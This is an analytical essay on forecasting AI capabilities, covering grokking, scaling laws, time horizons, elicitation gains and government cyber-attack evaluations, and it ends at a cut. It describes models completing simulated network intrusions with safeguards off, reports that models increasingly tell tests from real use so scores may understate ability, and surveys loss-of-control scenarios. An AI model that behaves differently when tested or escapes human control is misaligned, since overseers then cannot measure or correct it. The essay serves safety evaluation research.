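Some networks first memorize their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, and then, after much more training, quite suddenly get the new ones right. Researchers call this grokking. Power and colleagues first described it in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The training loss itself dropped during the leaps in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, but in grokking it has already levelled off before the jump, so it gives no warning.

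*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* summarizes a theoretical account that treats grokking as a competition between memorizing the examples and following the rule. In this account, small, steady changes to the parameters shift the balance until following the rule wins out. The paper also describes studies that found that the circuits that carry out the rule form gradually inside the network while performance on new examples stays flat, and that performance jumps when the circuits are complete enough to work.

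Whether this hidden progress supports premise 2 depends on what competence means. Competence jumped if it means what the network can do, but grew smoothly if it means how much of the necessary machinery exists. This smooth growth is less reassuring than the kind Schaeffer and colleagues found by rescoring, because they needed only the model's answers. To see hidden progress, researchers must look inside the network and know which circuits to look for. Whether they can do this early enough to forecast a dangerous ability is a separate question.

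Large language models also learn under different conditions from the networks that grok. Those networks train repeatedly on a small set of examples, whereas 93.4% of the documents in Du and colleagues' training text appeared only once. Du and colleagues think something similar to grokking could still happen to part of a model's knowledge, because a model may fit some patterns, such as addition, long before it fits the text as a whole. Berti and colleagues report that another group produced grokking on multi-step reasoning questions about real-world facts after adding more facts to the training data.

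### Evidence from thousands of models

The best evidence for gradual improvement comes from Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues. They analyzed a much larger collection of models from a public leaderboard, with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. They fitted flexible curves of score against model size, allowing for differences between architectures. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the flat stretch followed by a sharp rise that is typical of emergence. The curves were continuous, often wavy, and levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of the harder benchmarks, scores declined beyond that size.

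MMLU and GSM8K were among the 12, and Du and colleagues had found a turning point on both. The two results are compatible because their threshold is a level of loss, which models reach at different sizes depending on how much text they train on. A graph of thousands of models by size would therefore spread the turning point out. Zhao and colleagues' results also predict a gradual average over many models, even if each model either has a skill or lacks it.

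Sun and Wang's result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that an ability appears suddenly at the same size in every model. The gradual curve is the right one for a government that wants to know what models of a given size can typically do, but it is much less useful to a company that wants to know whether its next model will have a skill its last one lacked.

### From small networks to frontier models

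None of the experiments that found abrupt changes used a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The largest model Du and colleagues used had 32 billion parameters, and it showed a bend rather than a jump. Zhao and colleagues' addition and grammar networks were tiny, and their 80 versions of Qwen2.5 shared everything except two randomized layers, so the results may differ from those of 80 complete training runs. Baherwani and colleagues used models with fewer than a billion parameters and say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

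The thresholds and success rates in these experiments therefore don't indicate what to expect from frontier models. But the experiments also show that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in its parts, and this applies to models of any size because it is a matter of arithmetic. They don't show whether a dangerous ability would behave like one of the parts or like the average. Breaking into a computer network, for example, takes many skills. If a model can make up for a missing skill with others, its success rate should rise gradually as it learns them. If every skill is essential, the model will fail until it learns the last one, and an ability that took years to build up could then appear within a single training run.

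## Whether continuous measures predict success on dangerous tasks

According to premise 3, people can foresee competence that improves smoothly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a test. Under this test, the emergence of a capability is a mirage if someone can predict whether a model still in training will have it by extrapolating a smoothly rising surrogate metric. A curve that looks smooth afterwards is not enough.

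To pass this test, a surrogate metric has to meet four conditions:

- It changes early, while every model still fails the task itself.
- A given value of it goes with roughly the same chance of success in different models.
- Forecasters know that relationship before the first success.
- Researchers measure it on the dangerous task or a close relative.

Loss on general text meets the first condition but not the last, so Gwern's imagined forecaster could extrapolate it and still not know when a model would be able to hack computers. Another commenter recalled that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had seemed to arrive with almost no precursor, but gave no data. A defender of the paper replied that hardly anyone had tried to build a good benchmark for hacking. After Wei called this an open question, several groups looked for surrogate measures that predict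 pass-or-fail scores, mostly on ordinary benchmarks.

### Why the probability of the right answer is not enough

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the mirage paper, examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the paper calculated the correlation between a model's score and the computation used to train the model. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together.

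On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they started with the log probability that a model gave to the correct answer. About 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. They then divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the answer options, a necessary step towards grading the question, and that share fell to 40%. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

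The loss on the correct answer can fail to predict the grade because the grade also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a tempting wrong answer 0.5%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. (These are low because the model could write any text at all.) The loss on the correct answer falls from 4.6 to 3.2, yet the smaller model gets the question right and the larger one gets it wrong. To predict the grade, a forecaster has to predict both probabilities.

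The Brier score does not fix this, because it also depends on the wrong options. In the 2024 paper, switching to it made little or no difference to the correlations, while switching to accuracy lowered them further. So although the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, it did not make scores easier to predict from computation. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, because a wrong option overtaking the right one on one question doesn't cancel an error on another. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, but they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately.

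A correlation doesn't show that a measure can forecast performance, and none of the models had more than 13 billion parameters. Hacking also lacks the short list of wrong answers that a multiple-choice question has. The mechanism could still apply to hacking, because as a model becomes more likely to take the right action, its probability of taking a plausible wrong one may rise even more.

### How often scores follow the loss

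*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often benchmark scores follow a simple curve when plotted against loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or rose sharply after staying flat.

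The 39% comes from one collection of tasks, so it doesn't give the probability that a dangerous ability will be predictable. A more serious problem for forecasters is that results on the same task could differ between experiments. Lourie and his co-authors compared the earlier study with another that used some of the same training text and tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one study's scores followed a clean curve, while the other's changed direction. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

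Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome these difficulties. In a later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about part of the problem. They fitted scaling laws for loss to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million. Their success depended on how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. They could not estimate a law reliably when they tried 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

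Even the well-tuned laws became unreliable far beyond the model sizes measured. The researchers made several independent estimates, each from 128 training runs. The estimates agreed well near the measured sizes, but small differences between them grew with extrapolation to larger models.

The 2026 paper also relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they trained on the same data. This would satisfy the second condition for a surrogate, but only while the data stays the same. If a company improves its training text for the next model, a given loss may no longer correspond to the same capabilities. Even with fixed data, a forecaster can infer from equal loss that two models will have similar abilities, but not what those abilities will be.

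### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

If all existing models are at chance on a task, their scores contain almost no information about when a larger one will succeed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got some by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. Models fine-tuned on a benchmark began to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of development, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, they began to beat chance at a still higher loss.

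They used copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at intervals during its training, and fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of data. To the results they fitted the formula

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *E* is the loss at which performance starts to rise, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. They then reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a predicted threshold for models without fine-tuning. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters served as the check. On all four benchmarks the prediction was within 0.1 of the true threshold, in units of loss.

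To find out how much warning the method gives, Snell and colleagues withheld the later copies of the small model. They could still locate the threshold from models trained with a fraction of the computation needed to reach it:

| Benchmark | Content | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judgments of grammar | 2.3 times |
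| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

When developers increase parameters and data in proportion, computation grows with the square of model size. Four times the computation therefore trains a model only twice as large, and a developer who takes a bigger step would pass the threshold without a reliable prediction. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead in computation with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, on tasks where smaller models had already begun to succeed.

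They also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, where Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They estimated from fine-tuning results that the threshold was about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this estimate, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

This is the best evidence for premise 3 for abilities that no available model yet shows. The method's usefulness for dangerous abilities is less certain. It needs hundreds of training examples, and a company that applied it to hacking would have to train its models to hack. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents (models that take a series of actions with tools), because agents may have to combine many skills.

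### Forecasting a single training run

If models of the same design can turn out differently, as Zhao and colleagues found, even an accurate threshold would not predict what an individual model will do. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to forecast individual runs from signals inside the network.

Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which Baherwani and colleagues had traced to two attention heads. Howe tracked the head that attends to the previous token because it forms first. In 30 small networks that differed only in their random seed, its appearance predicted the arrival of induction a median of 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. The training loss ranked the runs just as well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

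Howe also set up training runs in which induction could not develop. In the first set, the signal gave no false alarms. He then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was blocked. The false alarms disappeared when he also required a small improvement in the network's behaviour. Forecasts of dangerous abilities would need similar controls, because a component that many abilities share can appear without the dangerous ability.

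Howe's results come from a single-author preprint on one simple ability, mostly in two-layer networks. He says he has not shown that the method works for frontier models. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor inside the network, and a company with one large training run has no blocked runs to compare it with.

### Time horizons

Researchers who test dangerous abilities usually have to work with finished models and pass-or-fail tasks. They can still get a continuous measure by varying the difficulty of the tasks instead of giving partial credit. The time horizon, for example, uses task length as its measure of difficulty. METR, a research non-profit, uses it for software tasks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for hacking tasks.

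AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates how the model's success rate changes with task length. The model's horizon is the length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which means that it would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The horizon can rise from 2 minutes to 4 to 8 while models still fail every task that takes an expert a day.

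METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1 and a sixteenth if *β* is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

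In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model for METR's results. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by *h*:

chance of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

This is the exact-match formula again, with minutes in place of tokens and the risk of failure per minute in place of the loss per token. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves give these results:

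| Required chance of success | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, S-shaped curve with *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds |

The constant-hazard and S-shaped curves are close enough on short tasks that ordinary test results might not distinguish them, but they differ widely on long tasks. For a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, constant hazard gives about a 1 in 19 million chance of completing a 20-hour task. The S-shaped curve with *β* = 1 gives a 5% chance, which would matter a great deal if an attacker could try repeatedly.

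Neither curve is obviously right. Constant hazard leaves out an agent's ability to notice a mistake and recover from it. It also assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard, although AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. If difficulty varies, average success falls more slowly with length than constant hazard implies, because success stays higher on the easier long tasks.

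AISI's own tests could not settle the question because the tasks were too short. The longest took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend AISI had estimated from earlier models would have expected progress, but both models did substantially better than that trend.

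### Counting steps in a simulated attack

AISI has also measured partial progress on one long task, The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in which a model must steal data from a protected database. The model has to find its way around the network, steal passwords and move from one machine to another. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

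The number of steps completed changes well before any model finishes the whole task. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation a model used during an attempt and had not levelled off at the largest budgets. Steps completed therefore meet the first condition for a surrogate, and they are measured on the task itself.

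Soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts.

An average of 16 steps does not determine a completion rate. If every attempt ended after step 16, the rate would be zero. If half the attempts finished and the other half achieved nothing, it would be 50%. A forecaster could fill the gap by assuming that every step has the same chance of ending the attempt, which is Ord's model with steps instead of minutes:

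| Model | Average steps | Completion rates the average allows | Rate if all steps are equally risky | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0% to 50% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 0% to 69% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The assumption gives too high a rate for both models. Ten attempts are too few to reject it, since a model with a true rate of 22% would fail all ten about 9% of the time. They are also too few to show that Opus 4.6 could not finish.

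Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts were complete attacks, and these contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. The other seven averaged about 18 steps each, not much more than Opus 4.6 managed. Much of the rise in the average came from the complete attacks themselves, so that part of the rise could not have served as a warning of them.

Before April 2026, the step counts would have supported a forecast that a somewhat better model might complete an attack, which was useful information that recording only failures would have hidden. They would not have supported a forecast of 30%, because nobody had yet seen how the number of steps finished relates to the chance of completing an attack.

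A record of where each attempt ended would help more than the average. If attempts end at many different points, the model probably has to become more reliable throughout, and complete attacks should gradually become more common. If they all end at the same point, one new skill could take a model from no complete attacks to many. Researchers could check for this by starting a model just past that point and seeing whether it can finish the attack.

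AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, illustrates the second possibility. It targets industrial control equipment, and Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily reflect the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the attack. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are more informative about forecasting, because AISI obtained them from a newer version of the same model, without waiting for a new release.

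### A forecast about a hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 it announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

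AISI had more relevant data than almost any other forecaster, including time horizons and step counts. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report on the announcement, AISI had revised its forecasts of hacking ability upwards throughout the year, and progress still exceeded them. This counts against premise 3 for a dangerous task, but it is one missed prediction, and a better method might have succeeded.

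The test was also easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The result therefore does not show that the models could have solved the test as designed, or that they could defeat an organization actively defending itself.

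Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic, but partial progress is harder to count without the ready-made list of steps that The Last Ones has. Researchers would have to decide which discoveries bring a model closer to the goal, and there may be routes they have not thought of.

Time and cost are still continuous measures on such a test, but only once a model can pass it. The median successful attempt took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, while the cost fell from $429 to $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so it has no time to report. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test models from two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. This would test getting in separately from taking control afterwards, so a model that can do only one would no longer look the same as a model that can do neither.

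## Sudden gains without a larger model

The forecasting methods above are meant to find new abilities in new models. But people also get better results from models that are already trained, a practice researchers call elicitation. They can prompt a model differently, connect it to tools, fine-tune it or let it do more computation before it answers. Any of these can suddenly raise its success rate on a task.

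A scaling law cannot predict such a gain, because a better prompt doesn't change the model's size, training data or training computation. It doesn't change the loss either, since researchers measure that on a fixed set of texts. A model with a given loss can therefore have different success rates depending on how people use it. Even if forecasters knew exactly how scores vary with loss, that relationship would hold only for the elicitation methods in use when the scores were measured.

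### How elicitation raises success

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses addition as its example of an ability that emerges unpredictably. It reports that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if it has to write the answer immediately, it must do all the carrying within that limit. Writing out each column and what to carry first lets it use those results when it writes the answer.

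Ganguli and colleagues found a jump in GPT-3's addition between two sizes of model, whereas this jump came between two prompts. Model size and prompting can also interact, because a prompting technique may start to work only at a certain size. A larger model can therefore make an old technique useful.

Developers now train models to reason in steps without a special prompt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. The model looks up the numbers assigned to a list of words and keeps a running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four steps, while R1, the version trained to reason first, managed more than 100.

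A model that multiplies unreliably can use a calculator, and one that can run its own code can read the error messages and correct its mistakes. The software that connects a model to such tools, stores its notes and tells it to continue is called a scaffold. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained "student" models to match, without a scaffold, what a "teacher" model could do with one. Students of the same size as their teachers never caught up, although larger students and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also argues, on an unproven assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems beyond a model limited to brief reasoning. Testing a model without a scaffold could therefore miss what it can do with one.

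Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but costs far less than the original training. It can teach the model to use a tool or give it practice at one kind of task. A model can also use more computation per answer by reasoning for longer, checking its work, or producing many solutions and choosing the best.

These methods spread at different speeds. A prompt is a few sentences, so anyone who reads it can use it the same day. A scaffold is ordinary software that people can copy. Fine-tuning requires training examples and access to the model's parameters or to a service that adjusts them. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples written by a leading model. Extra computation requires only money, and the amount needed decreases as the price per token falls.

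### Measuring gains in training computation

Ten points on a math test and ten points on a programming test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well with a new technique as a model trained with computation *C*′ does without it, then:

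compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*

For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was more than 20. Other estimates by Davidson and colleagues include:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per answer |
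|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold for agents | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tasks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, though they did no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold per year, so a technique with a gain of 5 is worth about a year of that growth on tasks where it works. A gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on other tasks, since a calculator, for example, does not improve a model's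 French.

In 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, applied the same idea to newer systems. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against training computation for ordinary models, then used the curve to estimate how much computation an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. On three science and math benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10 times as much, within a range of 1 to 100 times. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training computation than their ordinary counterparts. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, and roughly a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed no improvement.

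Some recent gains are much smaller. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, found that Claude Opus 5.0 used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently with a more elaborate scaffold, a gain equivalent to 1.4 months of progress. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped. It also raised the total cost by 53%.

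### A task with fifty steps

Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps in a row, and any mistake ruins the task. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or 8%. If better tools raise its reliability to 99% per step, that chance rises to 0.99^50, or 61%. This is the exact-match formula with steps in place of tokens.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 | Average steps before the first mistake |
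|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 18 |
| 96% | 13% | 21 |
| 97% | 22% | 25 |
| 98% | 36% | 31 |
| 99% | 61% | 39 |

The chance of success rises about eightfold while the average number of steps roughly doubles, so the pass-or-fail score makes the improvement look larger, and the jump is partly an artifact. But both measures change on the day the agent gets its new tools. Schaeffer and colleagues could make a sudden improvement look gradual by rescoring because they were comparing models of different sizes. Here there is only one model, so no choice of metric will spread its improvement over several years.

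The jump is also real for anyone who needs all 50 steps done. A developer would need a model about six times as large to get the same improvement from size alone, if errors fell with size as fast as they did for GPT-3 on three-digit addition.

Like Ord's constant-hazard model, the calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that mistakes are never recovered from. Sinha and colleagues use the same assumptions to illustrate how small gains per step add up, but their experiments contradict the assumption of equal reliability. Models without step-by-step reasoning made more mistakes when the conversation contained their own earlier ones, and this was also true of larger models. For such a model, a tool that prevents early mistakes could help more than the formula implies. An agent that can recover from mistakes would start well above 8%, so it would have less to gain.

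### One model with two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports a large jump on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so it is not pass or fail. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter.

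The standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every company's models. With it, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to shorten long conversations, which is called compaction.

The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's full results allow a closer comparison:

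| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the maximum setting, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points and lowered the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. With the better memory, even the lowest setting scored higher than the best result on the standard harness.

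OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI was judging its own product, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

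All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these differences, because a system scores higher by using fewer actions. However, ARC Prize noticed a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in how the models play. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, and outside developers could switch them on, so the higher score doesn't show that Astra suddenly became more capable between the two tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's score jumped when the test began to measure what users could already do. When somebody invents a new technique, what users can do also jumps. A safety evaluator who relied only on a minimal harness would be surprised in either case.

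### How much evaluators miss

Companies could reduce such surprises by trying the best prompts, tools and budgets before they release a model, which should leave little for users to discover. Some evidence supports this. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with the specialized programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Neither commercial agent outperformed METR's scaffolds in measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A competent evaluator can apparently get most of what current scaffolds offer, at least on those tasks.

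Other comparisons found larger gaps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier METR work in which elicitation affected results on some agent tasks much more than model version did. Pimpale and colleagues, as cited by Starace, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and file reading. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model he tested, had the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 percentage points on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and the gap is 14 points if they count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain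 part of the difference. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was about 6 points.

Limits on computation can hide more capability than a poor scaffold does. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit for each hacking task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A sevenfold rise would take about 13 months at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI had estimated with the smaller budget. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 2.5 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that could finish with a larger budget.

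More computation helps on some tasks much more than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of about 12 points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Much larger budgets than usual added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark. Feedback explains some of the variation. On a broad set of expert questions, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it was not. Hacking is closer to the case with feedback, because an attacker can see whether an attempt has worked.

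The effect of a larger token budget is at least partly predictable. Success on AISI's hacking tests rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, as does the number of steps completed in The Last Ones. An evaluator can extend this trend to estimate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve, although the trend must flatten somewhere below 100%. The estimate will also go out of date, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Checking it on long tasks takes many tokens. By AISI's figures, an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week of work.

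Evaluators also have to consider whether a model performs as well as it can during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a low score may reflect how a model behaves when tested rather than what it can do.

Testing before release can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which a company starts its protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability it considers dangerous. Past gains are a rough guide to how large the buffer should be. A buffer equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training computation would cover many of the techniques in their survey, but on two math benchmarks, fine-tuning on cleaner data and taking the most common of many answers produced a gain equivalent to more than 2,000 times the training computation.

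## Which catastrophes are all-or-nothing

How large a safety buffer a company needs depends partly on the harm it is guarding against. If it slightly underestimates a model's skill at fraud, swindlers will take somewhat more money than it expected, but if it underestimates a model's ability to seize power, nobody may be able to correct the mistake afterwards. Premise 4 of the argument for reassurance is that harm grows gradually whenever competence does, with no exception for cases like the second.

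### Thresholds that people draw and thresholds in the world

Some sharp lines exist only in the definition of a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of harm on a catastrophic scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) borrows a threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Counting events above such a threshold can also create a metric artifact. If the worst attack cost $1.3 billion one year and $1.5 billion the next, the count would go from zero to one although the damage had grown by only 15%.

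A nuclear chain reaction has a threshold that nobody chose. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split others. If each split causes an average of 0.99 more, a reaction that starts with a million splits has about 43 in its thousandth generation. If the average is 1.01 and the fuel lasts, it has about 21 billion.

One way to tell the two kinds of threshold apart is to ask whether an official could redefine them. Raising a damage threshold from $1.4 billion to $2 billion changes only the number of events counted, but no official can redefine the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Damage just below an official threshold is also nearly as bad as damage just above it, whereas a real threshold tends to produce two separate groups of outcomes with few in between.

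Definitions of existential catastrophe mix real thresholds with ones that exist only by definition. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for one decisive event and excludes a series of events that are bad only when added together. That usage makes every existential catastrophe all-or-nothing by definition. Extinction, though, is a real threshold, because even a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million who might rebuild.

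Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for descriptions of AI systems escaping human control. They found 40 scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate a cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and the outcomes included damaged infrastructure, pandemics, war and, in four cases, human extinction. Researchers evidently use "loss of control" for harms of very different sizes. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure both a disaster's severity and how long it would persist. Two disasters with equal costs would therefore look identical on their graph, even if people could recover from only one of them.

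### The hurdle and the coins

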